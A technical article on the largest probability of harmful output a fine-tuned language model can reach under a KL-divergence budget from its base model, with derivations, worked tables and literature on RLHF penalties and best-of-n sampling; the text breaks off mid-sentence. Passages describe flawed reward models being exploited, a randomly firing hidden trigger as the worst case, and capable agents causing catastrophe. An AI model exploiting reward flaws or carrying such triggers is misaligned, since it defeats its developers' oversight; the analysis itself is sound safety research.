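# Bounding the probability of a harmful event from a KL divergence budget

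## Base distribution, harm event and KL budget

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To keep a modified model close to the original, AI developers start with a system whose behaviour they know fairly well, change it by further training or by selecting among its outputs, and limit the KL divergence between the new and old output distributions. This limit is called a KL budget. The reasoning is that a system close to a well-behaved one should also behave well. If a harm is precisely defined, one can work out mathematically how far this reasoning holds.

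Suppose a base model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and a developer trains a new version whose KL divergence from the base is at most 2 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). In the worst case, the new version gives a harmful answer about 18 per cent of the time, far more than the few times or few dozen times in a million that 2 nats might suggest. This is possible because KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities over the new version's answers, so even a very large increase in the probability of harm is weighted only by how often the new version does harm.

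### Outputs, ratios and divergence

An output x is anything the system produces, such as a sentence, a long conversation or a sequence of actions. The base distribution P gives x a probability P(x), and the selected distribution Q gives it a probability Q(x) after training or selection. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The harm event H is the set of outputs that count as harmful. Its probability under P is the base harm rate p, and its probability under Q is the one we want to bound.

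The likelihood ratio of an output, Q(x)/P(x), is how many times more probable the output is under Q than under P. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over outputs drawn from Q:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x)/P(x) ), with the sum running over all outputs x.

Suppose a base model usually refuses a delicate question. A developer trains it to be more forthcoming, using a reward that does not distinguish harmful full answers from harmless ones.

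| Output | P | Q | Ratio Q/P | Log of ratio | Q × log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.208 |
| Vague answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer, harmless | 0.09 | 0.36 | 4 | 1.386 | 0.499 |
| Full answer, harmful | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 | 1.386 | 0.055 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.347 |

The last column adds up to 0.346 as printed because of rounding; the exact total is half of log 2, or about 0.347. The refusal row is negative because refusals became rarer, but the total can never be negative. *Lower tails via relative entropy* (Kozma and Samotij, 2021), a paper on random graphs, derives this in one line from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1. The probability of the harmful answer quadrupled, but its row contributes only 0.055 of the 0.347 nats because each logarithm is weighted by the answer's probability under Q, which is still small for the harmful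 answer.

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. One nat is 1/log 2, or about 1.44 bits, so the divergence in the table is exactly half a bit and the 2 nats of the opening example are about 2.9 bits. D(Q‖P) is also the average strength of the evidence, measured as a log likelihood ratio, that a single output drawn from Q came from Q rather than P. Two nats correspond to a likelihood ratio of e², about 7.4, which is where the intuition about "a few times in a million" comes from. But 7.4 is a geometric mean, so the ratio can be enormous for some outputs.

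The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the table gives D(P‖Q) = 0.277 nats instead of 0.347. The divergence D(Q‖P) is infinite if Q gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under P, so any finite budget rules out such outputs. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, count this as the main safety advantage of KL over other measures of closeness. It helps less with language models, because a standard language model gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability.

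Total variation distance is the most common alternative to KL divergence. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, and it equals half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)| over all outputs. In the table it is 0.30, the fall in refusals. Total variation is easy to interpret because it is symmetric, never exceeds 1, and is defined directly in terms of event probabilities. Its main drawback is that it constrains rare harms poorly. A limit of 0.01 lets a harm's probability rise from one in a million to just over one in a hundred, or from zero to one in a hundred. Cohen and colleagues also prove that when an agent maximises reward under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

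### The cost of conditioning

To condition P on an event A is to keep only the outputs in A and scale their probabilities up until they sum to one. Anyone with access to the base model can do it by brute force: draw outputs, throw away each one that falls outside A, and keep the first that falls inside. Call the result P_A. It gives an output in A the probability P(x)/P(A), and gives everything else zero. All the surviving outputs therefore have the same likelihood ratio, 1/P(A), and the average of its logarithm is immediate:

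D(P_A‖P) = log( 1/P(A) ).

Kozma and Samotij build their whole method on this identity. Conditioning a fair coin on heads gives a KL divergence of log 2, or one bit. Conditioning on an event with probability 1/20 gives 3.0 nats. Forcing the harmful answer every time would require log 100, or 4.6 nats, in the table above and log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, in the opening example.

There is no cheaper way of making A certain. Let Q be any distribution with Q(A) = 1. On A, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the product of Q(x)/P_A(x) and 1/P(A), so its logarithm splits in two and

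D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_A) + log( 1/P(A) ).

The term D(Q‖P_A) is zero when Q is P_A and positive otherwise. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) uses the same split to characterise the conditional distribution P_A as the closest distribution to P, in KL divergence, among those that give A probability 1.

With a KL budget of 2 nats, the developer cannot turn a one-in-a-million harm into a certainty, since that takes 13.8 nats. Q can make an event certain only if its base probability is at least e⁻², about 13.5 per cent. This does not yet show how far below certainty the probability of a rarer harm must stay.

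The formula also applies to conditioning on the absence of harm. In the opening example, this gives a KL divergence of log(1/0.999999), about a millionth of a nat. A perfectly harmless version of the model is therefore well within the budget, but so are many harmful ones. KL divergence measures the size of a change, regardless of whether the change is an improvement.

### Where the limit comes from

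Most KL limits in AI come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method people compare pairs or small groups of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to produce outputs that score well. The reward model makes mistakes, and they tend to be worst on outputs unlike the ones it learned from. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward. In the notation used here, their system maximised the average of

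r(x) − β log( Q(x)/P(x) ),

where r is the reward, P the model before this training and β a positive coefficient. Averaged over Q, the penalty is β times D(Q‖P). One of its purposes was to stop the model from drifting into regions where r no longer meant anything.

The KL penalty is common in RLHF but no longer universal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as typical, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 optimises an objective with the same kind of penalty. However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large-scale training runs that succeeded without the KL term. The argument for dropping it is that long chains of reasoning may need to move far from the initial model. Without the term,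 nothing in the objective limits the divergence.

Selection among samples produces a KL limit without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n outputs from P and returns the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that the resulting Q satisfies

D(Q‖P) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The right-hand side is only an upper bound, although earlier papers had used it as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues show this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better output, so the true divergence approaches log 2, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is still very useful because it needs no measurement and holds for any reward model. At n = 19 it is 1.997 nats, so the developer in the opening example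 could keep the promise of 2 nats by using best-of-19 sampling.

### Why a penalty is not a budget

A KL budget requires D(Q‖P) ≤ B. A KL penalty instead subtracts β D(Q‖P) from the expected reward, without setting a limit on the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) presents both problems. In both, the best Q is proportional to P(x) exp(r(x)/λ), a version of P tilted towards high reward. With a penalty, λ is the coefficient β. With a budget, λ must be set so that the divergence equals B, and its value depends on the reward and on P.

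For example, suppose the reward is 1 on some set A of outputs and 0 elsewhere, and β is 0.1. If the base model produces an output in A half the time, the optimal Q is 0.69 nats from P. If it does so once in 10,000 times, the same β gives an optimal Q that is 5.7 nats from P.

A penalty does imply a cap on the divergence when rewards are bounded. The optimal Q must do at least as well as the unchanged model P under the penalized objective, so the gain in average reward must be at least β times D(Q‖P). If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the divergence is therefore at most r_max/β. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proves a bound of this type for a method that steers a model during use. But the cap can be too large to help. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, it is 50 nats, enough to make certain an event that the base model would produce less than once in 10²¹ tries. Mroueh observes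 that most reward models have no upper limit on their scores, so this argument gives no cap for them.

In practice, developers rarely choose the coefficient β with a cap in mind. For InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, OpenAI picked the value at which human raters liked the answers best, around 0.01 to 0.02, and accepted whatever divergence resulted (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore used a controller that raised β by up to 2 per cent per step when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

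A target is closer to a budget, but runs can still miss it. The researchers behind *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control of this sort and still set a rule for discarding any run that finished above a divergence of 20. Two other traps are easier to overlook. Some training schemes periodically replace the reference model with the current one, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026)|

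 does to good effect. The penalty then measures the distance from the latest reference, and a series of short steps can add up to a long way from the original P. There is also plain error: *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that a straightforward way of coding the penalty does not enforce any KL regularisation, whatever the coefficient.

Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, using a fixed penalty on KL divergence. Once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty became "swamped and ignored". When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. So they built the limit into the model's architecture. Their policy takes a KL budget as input and cannot exceed it over the whole conversation. They set the budget at 10 or 20 nats.

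### What the question takes as given

For a base distribution P, harm event H and KL budget B, the permitted harm q* is the largest value of Q(H) over all distributions Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ B.

This setup assumes that P, or at least the base harm rate p, is known. It also assumes that H is a fixed set of outputs chosen without looking at Q, and that each output is either harmful or not, with no degrees of severity. If whether an answer is harmful depends on the prompt, one can either hold the prompt fixed or count it as part of the output.

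The only assumption about Q is the limit on its divergence. Q may come from a careful developer, a faulty reward model, or someone who wants the harm to happen and uses the entire budget to make it more likely. The 18 per cent in the opening example is therefore an upper bound, not a forecast, and knowing more about Q can lower it dramatically. For example, best-of-19 sampling fits within 2 nats, but it can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the 19 draws is harmful, which has a probability of at most 19 in a million.

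## The exact bound and the distribution that reaches it

The permitted harm q* depends only on the base harm rate p and the KL budget B. Other details of P and Q don't affect it, because we consider only whether each output is harmful.

### Reducing each output to harm or no harm

Write q for Q(H), the probability of harm under the selected distribution. An observer who learns only whether each output was harmful sees, in effect, two biased coins. One lands on "harm" with probability q and the other with probability p. The KL divergence between the coins is the binary KL:

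d(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

By the data-processing inequality, summarising the outputs cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. The divergence between the coins is therefore at most the divergence between the full distributions: d(q‖p) ≤ D(Q‖P).

The proof uses the log-sum inequality. Take non-negative numbers a₁, a₂, … with total a, and b₁, b₂, … with total b. Then

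Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ) ≥ a log(a/b),

with equality only if the ratio aᵢ/bᵢ is the same for every i. To see why, divide each aᵢ by a and each bᵢ by b. The results are two probability distributions, and their KL divergence cannot be negative. Multiply that divergence by a and it becomes exactly the left-hand side minus the right-hand side.

Now split the sum that defines D(Q‖P) into harmful and harmless outputs. The harmful outputs have total probability q under Q and p under P, so by the log-sum inequality their part of the sum is at least q log(q/p). The harmless part is at least (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) for the same reason. Adding the two gives

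d(q‖p) ≤ D(Q‖P) ≤ B.

It is worth keeping the terms that the inequality throws away. Let N be the set of harmless outputs, and let a subscript stand for conditioning, as in P_H. Then

D(Q‖P) = d(q‖p) + q D(Q_H‖P_H) + (1 − q) D(Q_N‖P_N).

Q's divergence can come from changes in how often harm occurs, in the mix of harmful outputs, or in the mix of harmless ones. In the model that a developer trained to refuse less, harmful answers rose from 1 to 4 per cent at a total divergence of 0.347 nats. The rise in harm accounts for only 0.026 nats. The other 0.321 came from changes in the mix of harmless outputs, mostly a shift from refusals to full answers.

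### Solving for the permitted harm

The slope of the binary KL as q changes is

log( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ),

which is positive whenever q is above p. The binary KL therefore climbs steadily from 0 at q = p to log(1/p) at q = 1. For any budget in between, exactly one value q* above p satisfies d(q*‖p) = B, and every larger probability of harm would need more than B nats. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019), in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, prove the bound in this form. They wanted to limit the chance that a learning algorithm does much worse on new data than on its training data, but their result applies to any event and any pair of distributions.

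There is no closed formula for q*, but bisection finds it quickly. Start with the interval from p to 1 and compute the binary KL at the midpoint. If the result is above B, keep the lower half of the interval; otherwise keep the upper half. For a base harm rate of one in a million and a budget of 2 nats, the first steps go like this:

| Trial q | d(q‖10⁻⁶), in nats | Compared with B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
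| 0.5 | 6.21 | too high |
| 0.25 | 2.89 | too high |
| 0.125 | 1.35 | too low |
| 0.1875 | 2.11 | too high |
| 0.15625 | 1.73 | too low |
| 0.171875 | 1.92 | too low |
| 0.1796875 | 2.01 | too high |

Each step halves the interval, and the process converges to q* = 0.1787. Harm is now about 179,000 times more probable, but the natural logarithm of 179,000 is only 12.1, and the divergence multiplies it by the new probability of harm, 0.1787, which gives 2.16 nats. Harmless outputs have become less probable, so their term is negative, at −0.16 nats, and the total is 2 nats.

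At the same base rate, the maximum probability of harm is 5.1 per cent for a budget of half a nat, 9.5 per cent for 1 nat, 41 per cent for 5 nats and 76 per cent for 10 nats.

Issa and colleagues also derive a slightly looser, closed-form bound. They replace the entropy term in the binary KL, −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), with the larger quantity (log 4)√(q(1 − q)), which turns the problem into a quadratic equation. In the running example, the equation's larger root is 18.4 per cent, close to the exact bound.

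### Where the bound stops excluding anything

At q = 1 the binary KL equals log(1/p), which is the KL divergence of P conditioned on harm from P itself. Once the budget reaches that threshold, 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million harm, the bound no longer rules out any probability of harm. Certainty first becomes possible at the threshold, but the bound is already weak just below it, allowing a 95 per cent probability of harm at 13 nats.

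A budget of B nats places no limit on the probability of any event whose base probability is at least e^(−B). Cohen and colleagues used budgets of 10 and 20 nats. At 10 nats, the bound is vacuous for any harm that the base model produces in at least one conversation in 22,000, and at 20 nats that threshold falls to one in 485 million.

The same threshold appears in robust reinforcement learning, which aims to train agents that perform well even if their model of the environment is somewhat wrong. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that plan against the worst transition probabilities within a KL budget of the estimated ones. Once the budget reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability, the worst case moves the agent to the worst reachable state with certainty.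 The worst case is then the same whether the estimated probability of that state was one in ten or one in a million, as long as it was not zero.

If p = 0, every finite budget keeps q at 0, because it rules out all outputs that are impossible under P. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. In KL-penalised training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, if the reference model has no chance of a correct answer, the optimal policy is the reference model itself. A standard language model never has p exactly equal to 0, so this case can't be used to guarantee that harm won't happen. At any positive p, a large enough budget permits q = 1.

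### The worst-case distribution

So far the argument shows that harm cannot exceed q*. To show that it can reach q*, build a distribution that does. Multiply the base probability of every harmful output by one factor and that of every harmless output by another:

Q*(x) = P(x) · q*/p if x is harmful,

Q*(x) = P(x) · (1 − q*)/(1 − p) if x is harmless.

In the running example the factors are about 179,000 and 0.82. Under Q*, the harmful outputs have total probability q* and the harmless ones 1 − q*, so Q* is a proper distribution. Its likelihood ratio takes only two values, and averaging their logarithms over Q* gives exactly d(q*‖p), which is B, so Q* uses the whole budget to raise the probability of harm.

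As long as B is below log(1/p), Q* is the only distribution within the budget that gives H probability q*. Suppose some Q has Q(H) = q* and D(Q‖P) ≤ B. The first term in the three-part split of its divergence is already B, so the other two must be zero. Then Q has the same relative probabilities as P among harmful outputs and among harmless ones, so it is Q*. When B equals log(1/p), P_H is the only worst case. When B is larger, P_H uses only part of the budget, and many distributions within the budget give H probability 1.

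Here is the earlier example again, next to the worst case for the same base model and the same 0.347 nats:

| Output | P | Q after training | Worst case Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.501 |
| Vague answer | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| Full answer, harmless | 0.090 | 0.360 | 0.075 |
| Full answer, harmful | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.174 |

The worst-case distribution gives more than four times as many harmful answers as the trained model, but is otherwise more like the base model P. It still refuses half the time, and its total variation distance from P is 0.16, compared with 0.30 for the trained model. Its harmless outputs occur in the same proportions to one another as in the base model, so examining only those outputs would not reveal the change.

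Anyone who can sample from P and recognise harm can also sample from Q*. They toss a coin that lands heads with probability q*, then draw outputs from P until they get a harmful one if the coin landed heads, or a harmless one if it landed tails. With p at one in a million, this takes about 179,000 draws per output on average, so it is slow in practice. Q* is also a mixture that behaves exactly like the base model about 82 per cent of the time and otherwise returns one of the base model's own harmful outputs. A hidden trigger that fires at random on about 18 per cent of uses would have this effect, with a KL divergence of 2 nats.

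The same distribution is an exponential tilt of P, like the optimum of KL-penalised training:

Q*(x) ∝ P(x) exp(λ · 1_H(x)).

Here 1_H(x) is the harm indicator, equal to 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for harmless ones, and λ is log( q*(1 − p)/(p(1 − q*)) ), about 12.3 in the running example. The tilt adds λ to the log-odds of harm, log(q/(1 − q)). Matrenok and colleagues prove that with a yes/no reward and penalty coefficient β, the unique optimum is a tilt that raises the log-odds of the rewarded event by 1/β. Their event is a correct answer, but the algebra is the same for any event. A developer who gave a reward of 1 for harm, with β = 0.081, would be training the model towards the worst-case distribution for a budget of 2 nats.

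λ is also the slope of the binary KL at q*, so a small increase in the budget raises the permitted probability of harm by 1/λ per nat. Around a budget of 2 nats, each extra tenth of a nat adds about 0.8 percentage points.

### Why no other formula can do better

Issa and colleagues give a short argument that no bound depending only on p and the divergence can be tighter than this one. Such a bound must hold for every output space, event and pair of distributions, including a space with just two outputs, where P gives the bad one probability p and Q gives it probability q*. The divergence is then exactly d(q*‖p), so the bound must be at least q*.

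The worst-case distribution Q* exists for any P and H, including a developer's own. This makes the point a little more strongly than Issa and colleagues do, because they replace the original outputs with a toy space, which might leave open whether real language models behave better. A tighter guarantee has to use some fact about Q beyond its divergence.

### A second derivation

Issa and colleagues also reach the exact bound by a different route, starting from the Donsker–Varadhan formula. This expresses KL divergence as the solution to a maximisation problem:

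D(Q‖P) = sup over f of { E_Q[f] − log E_P[e^f] }.

Here f is any function that assigns a number to each output, provided that E_P[e^f] is finite, and E_Q and E_P are averages under Q and P. The tilt of P by f, written P_f, is P(x)e^(f(x)) divided by E_P[e^f]. Writing out the logarithms shows that D(Q‖P) exceeds the expression in braces by exactly D(Q‖P_f). The formula follows because D(Q‖P_f) is never negative and is zero when P_f equals Q. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* uses the same identity to prove that the tilt is the only optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

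Now choose f to be t on harmful outputs and 0 on harmless ones, with t positive. The average of f under Q is tq, and the average of e^f under P is 1 + (e^t − 1)p. Rearranging gives

q ≤ ( B + log(1 + (e^t − 1)p) ) / t.

Every positive t gives a valid bound, but not always a useful one. In the running example, t = 1 gives a limit of 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Setting t = 10 gives 20.2 per cent, and t = log(1/p) = 13.8 gives 19.5 per cent. The best choice, t = 12.3, gives 17.9 per cent. Issa and colleagues prove that minimising over t always recovers the exact bound. The best t is the λ of the worst-case distribution, as expected from the identity, because the inequality holds with equality only when Q is itself the tilt.

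This route is convenient in practice because one can pick a reasonable t in advance and get a correct bound without solving an equation.

### Harm that comes in degrees

Many harms are matters of degree, or depend on what happens after the output leaves the system. Suppose each output x has a harm score s(x) between 0 and 1. It could measure severity, or the probability that somebody comes to harm as a result. The bound still holds with average scores in place of probabilities:

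d( E_Q[s] ‖ E_P[s] ) ≤ D(Q‖P).

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2018) proves this by pairing each output x with a random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because u is drawn independently of x and in the same way under Q and P, adding it doesn't change the divergence. The pair (x, u) counts as harmful if u ≤ s(x). An output with score 0.3 is then harmful 30 per cent of the time, and the overall probability of harm equals the average score. Since harm is now a yes/no event, the ordinary bound applies.

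An average score of one in a million can therefore rise to at most 0.179 within 2 nats. Unlike the yes/no bound, this one can be very loose. If every output has a score of 0.01, no selection can change the average, yet the bound allows it to reach 0.58. This happens because the worst case for the pairs requires selecting on u as well as x, while a real system chooses only x. A developer who knows how the scores are distributed under P can get a tighter bound from the Donsker–Varadhan formula with f = t · s(x). The average score under Q is then at most (B + log E_P[e^(ts)])/t for any t > 0, and minimizing over t gives the sharp limit.

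### The inequality read backwards

By the same inequality, a system must move at least d(q‖p) nats from its base to raise the probability of an event from p to q, and the two-level distribution achieves this minimum. Raising a one-in-a-million event to an even chance takes at least 6.2 nats, whether the event is a dangerous answer or a brilliant proof. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses a convenient form of this bound, in which raising an event's probability from δ or less to at least one half takes at least ½ log(1/(4δ)) nats.

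Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the backward reading to training language models on mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?*. In the method they examine, a model attempts each problem several times, a verifier marks the attempts, and the model trains on pairs of one accepted and one rejected solution. More attempts allow harder problems into the training data. If a problem yields its first correct solution on attempt N, Rao and colleagues estimate the model's success rate on that problem at 1/N. Raising that rate to η takes at least d(η‖1/N) nats of KL divergence, which for large N is roughly η log N minus the binary entropy of η.

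Raising the probability of success from 1/N, the estimate from one success in N attempts, to 90 per cent requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37 nats at N = 2 and 2.18 nats at N = 16. Rao and colleagues see shifts as large as the second as a source of instability and propose a method that makes only two attempts and has the model correct its failures. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method averaged 22.2 on five mathematics benchmarks, against 20.7 for the usual method with 16 attempts. The smaller shift required is one possible reason for the difference, but the experiment does not isolate it, since the two methods also train on different kinds of solutions. The estimate 1/N is also rough, because it rests on a single success.

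In robust reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues use the backward reading to construct problems that are hard to learn. In one of them, the agent starts in a state that gives no reward and tries to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. An adversary with a budget of δ nats tries to keep it in the starting state. To let the adversary succeed with probability greater than γ, the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward, they set the estimated probability of staying at γe^(−δ/γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 2, this is just under 10 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent uses 1.78 nats, which leaves the adversary enough budget to raise it slightly further.

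The bound is the same for good and bad events, so a budget small enough to rule out a large rise in rare harms also rules out a large rise in equally rare successes. If training is meant to bring out abilities that the base model almost never shows, a budget that allows this also allows a similar rise in equally rare harms.

### Optimisers that do not seek harm

Hardly anybody trains a model to be harmful, and training for helpfulness seems very unlikely to produce the worst-case distribution. It would have to multiply the probability of every harmful output by the same enormous factor while keeping all other outputs in proportion to one another. The worst case can therefore seem to be of only mathematical interest.

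Even training that did aim at harm would probably miss the exact worst case. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal tilt, weakening the KL penalty tends to concentrate the model on a handful of rewarded outputs. Changing the mix of harmful outputs then uses some of the budget without making harm more frequent. Even so, the reduction in harm can be surprisingly small. A model that uses only one harmful output, which accounts for a hundredth of the base model's harm, can still produce it about 13 per cent of the time within 2 nats, compared with 17.9 per cent in the worst case.

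An optimiser can produce harm without aiming at it. Suppose a flawed reward model gives a score of 1 to a small set A of outputs that exploit the flaw, and 0 to everything else. Suppose also that A has a base probability of two in a million, and half of that probability belongs to harmful outputs. With a KL budget of 2 nats, the distribution that maximises expected reward puts 18.9 per cent of its probability on A, so 9.5 per cent of outputs are harmful. That is more than half the highest probability of harm the budget allows.

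Suppose instead that the favoured set A is much larger, with a base probability of 13.5 per cent, and contains all the harmful outputs. Conditioning on A also uses 2 nats, but the probability of harm rises only to about 7 in a million. The two cases differ in how rare the rewarded outputs are and how much of their probability is harmful.

Some evidence suggests that the rare outputs which pass a test are worse than the common ones. Rao and colleagues asked human experts to check mathematics solutions that their automatic verifier had accepted. When a problem had needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28 per cent of the accepted solutions were wrong. The figure was 35 per cent for problems that needed three or four attempts, and 49 per cent for those that needed five to eight. These results show how selecting for a good property, here correct mathematics,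 can also select for failures of the test. They are not direct evidence about dangerous outputs, since a wrong solution to a mathematics problem is a mild harm.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues for a much broader claim, that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the goal contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The proof uses the backward reading, with safety as the rare event. In the simplest version, each possible outcome is safe with some small probability, independently of the others, and only a fraction of outcomes are attainable. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability v, its goal must contain at least d(v‖p_safe) nats of information, divided by the attainable fraction. If one outcome in a million is safe and one in a thousand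 is attainable, even a 50 per cent chance of safety needs about 6,200 nats, or 9,000 bits.

The theorem depends heavily on the independence assumption, under which an agent that learns one outcome is safe learns nothing about similar outcomes. Real systems do generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the difficulty remains, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. Their remedy is partly a KL limit. They prove that, under mild conditions, however little information the goal carries, there is some goal and some strength of KL penalty with which the agent does better than its uninformed starting point, but a developer can't use this result to find the right strength.

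This does not make the worst case likely, but assuming that the optimiser does not select for harm is not enough to lower the 17.9 per cent bound. Other facts about the selection can lower it. The simplest is a cap on the likelihood ratio, because the probability of harm can then grow by no more than that factor.

Knowing the reward can also tighten the bound. Suppose training reaches its optimum, so that Q is proportional to P(x) exp(r(x)/β), and no harmful output has a reward above the average under the base model P. Q's normalizing constant is the average of exp(r/β) under P. Because the exponential function is convex, this constant is at least the exponential of the average reward divided by β. Every harmful output therefore has a likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) of at most 1, so harm is no more likely under Q than under P, whatever the divergence. The condition is hard to check because it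 must hold even for harmful outputs that nobody has seen and the reward model has never scored.

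## Why permitted harm falls only with the logarithm of the base rate

If a budget permits too much harm, a developer can cut the budget or start from a safer base model. With a safer base, permitted harm falls much less than the base rate does, because it falls only with the logarithm of that rate. The table gives the permitted harm q*, found by solving d(q*‖p) = B, for a range of base harm rates p and KL budgets B in nats.

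| Base harm rate p | B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 8.1% | 36% | 58% | 100% |
| 10⁻³ | 3.7% | 22% | 39% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.3% | 16% | 28% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.2% | 9.5% | 17.9% | 76% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.68% | 5.9% | 11.4% | 52% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.47% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 39% |

From the top row to the bottom, the base rate falls by a factor of ten billion, but with a budget of 2 nats the permitted harm falls only by a factor of seven. Halving the permitted harm requires roughly squaring the base rate. Going from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ lowers the permitted harm from 58 to 28 per cent, and going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² lowers it from 17.9 to 8.3 per cent.

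The logarithmic rate applies to the worst case. Under best-of-19 sampling, which also stays within 2 nats, the probability of harm falls roughly in proportion to p. A safer base is still worth having, but a KL budget alone can't guarantee most of that safety.

### The leading term

The logarithm appears when the binary KL is split into three pieces:

d(q‖p) = q log(1/p) + (1 − q) log( 1/(1 − p) ) − h(q).

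Here h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the binary entropy, which is never negative and never exceeds log 2. For a rare harm, the middle piece is no larger than about p, so it hardly matters. The base rate then enters only through log(1/p). Setting the divergence equal to B gives

q* ≈ ( B + h(q*) ) / log(1/p).

If p shrinks while B stays fixed, q* shrinks too, and its entropy goes to zero. What remains is

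q* ≈ B / log(1/p).

The denominator is the KL divergence, in nats, needed to make the harm certain. If the budget is a given fraction of that amount, the harm can occur with a probability of about that fraction. In the running example, the budget is 2 nats and certainty requires 13.8, so the harm can occur roughly 14.5 per cent of the time.

The approximation gives 14.5 per cent, below the exact 17.9, because it omits the entropy term, which shrinks slowly as p falls. At p = 10⁻¹² it gives 7.2 per cent against an exact 8.3, and even at p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ it is too low by 2 or 3 per cent of the exact value. Putting the estimate back into the formula with the entropy term improves it quickly. Starting from 14.5 per cent, the first pass gives 17.5 and the second gives 17.8.

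The simple approximation B/log(1/p) can only underestimate the permitted probability of harm. To see why, suppose a system returns one of the base model's harmful outputs with probability α and an ordinary output from P the rest of the time. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture's divergence is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. The ordinary part has divergence zero and the harmful part has divergence log(1/p), so the mixture's divergence is at most α log(1/p) nats. With α = B/log(1/p), the system stays within the budget and produces a harmful output with probability at least α.

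### A closed-form upper bound

An upper bound takes one line. The middle piece of the binary KL is not negative and the entropy is at most log 2, so d(q‖p) ≥ q log(1/p) − log 2. Since d(q*‖p) is at most B,

q* ≤ (B + log 2) / log(1/p).

The upper bound, (B + log 2)/log(1/p), is 2.693/13.816, or 19.5 per cent, in the running example. The mixture gives a lower bound of B/log(1/p), so the permitted harm lies between the two, and no better proof can remove the logarithm.

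*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) proves the bound in this way. *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) proves the same inequality in bits, where log 2 becomes 1, and compares its proof to a technique in information theory that goes back at least to 1968. Gerchinovitz and colleagues obtain the bound as the simplest case of Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how well anyone can identify the true hypothesis among N candidates. The harmful event corresponds to a correct guess. A blind guess is right with probability 1/N, and data that carry K nats of information on average raise this to at most (K + log 2)/log N.

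Bassily and colleagues also give an example in which the bound is tight. The event has probability 1/n under the base distribution and one half under the selected distribution. The divergence is then close to ½ log n − log 2, for which the formula gives a bound of one half. The bound is tight here because the binary entropy reaches log 2 at exactly one half. It is looser at other probabilities, and very loose for small budgets.

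Issa and colleagues sharpen it in two ways. The first replaces log 2 with log(2 − p), which follows from setting t = log(1/p) in the Donsker–Varadhan bound and makes no practical difference for a rare harm. The second is their quadratic bound, which is a real improvement when the budget is small, as the figures for p = 10⁻⁶ show:

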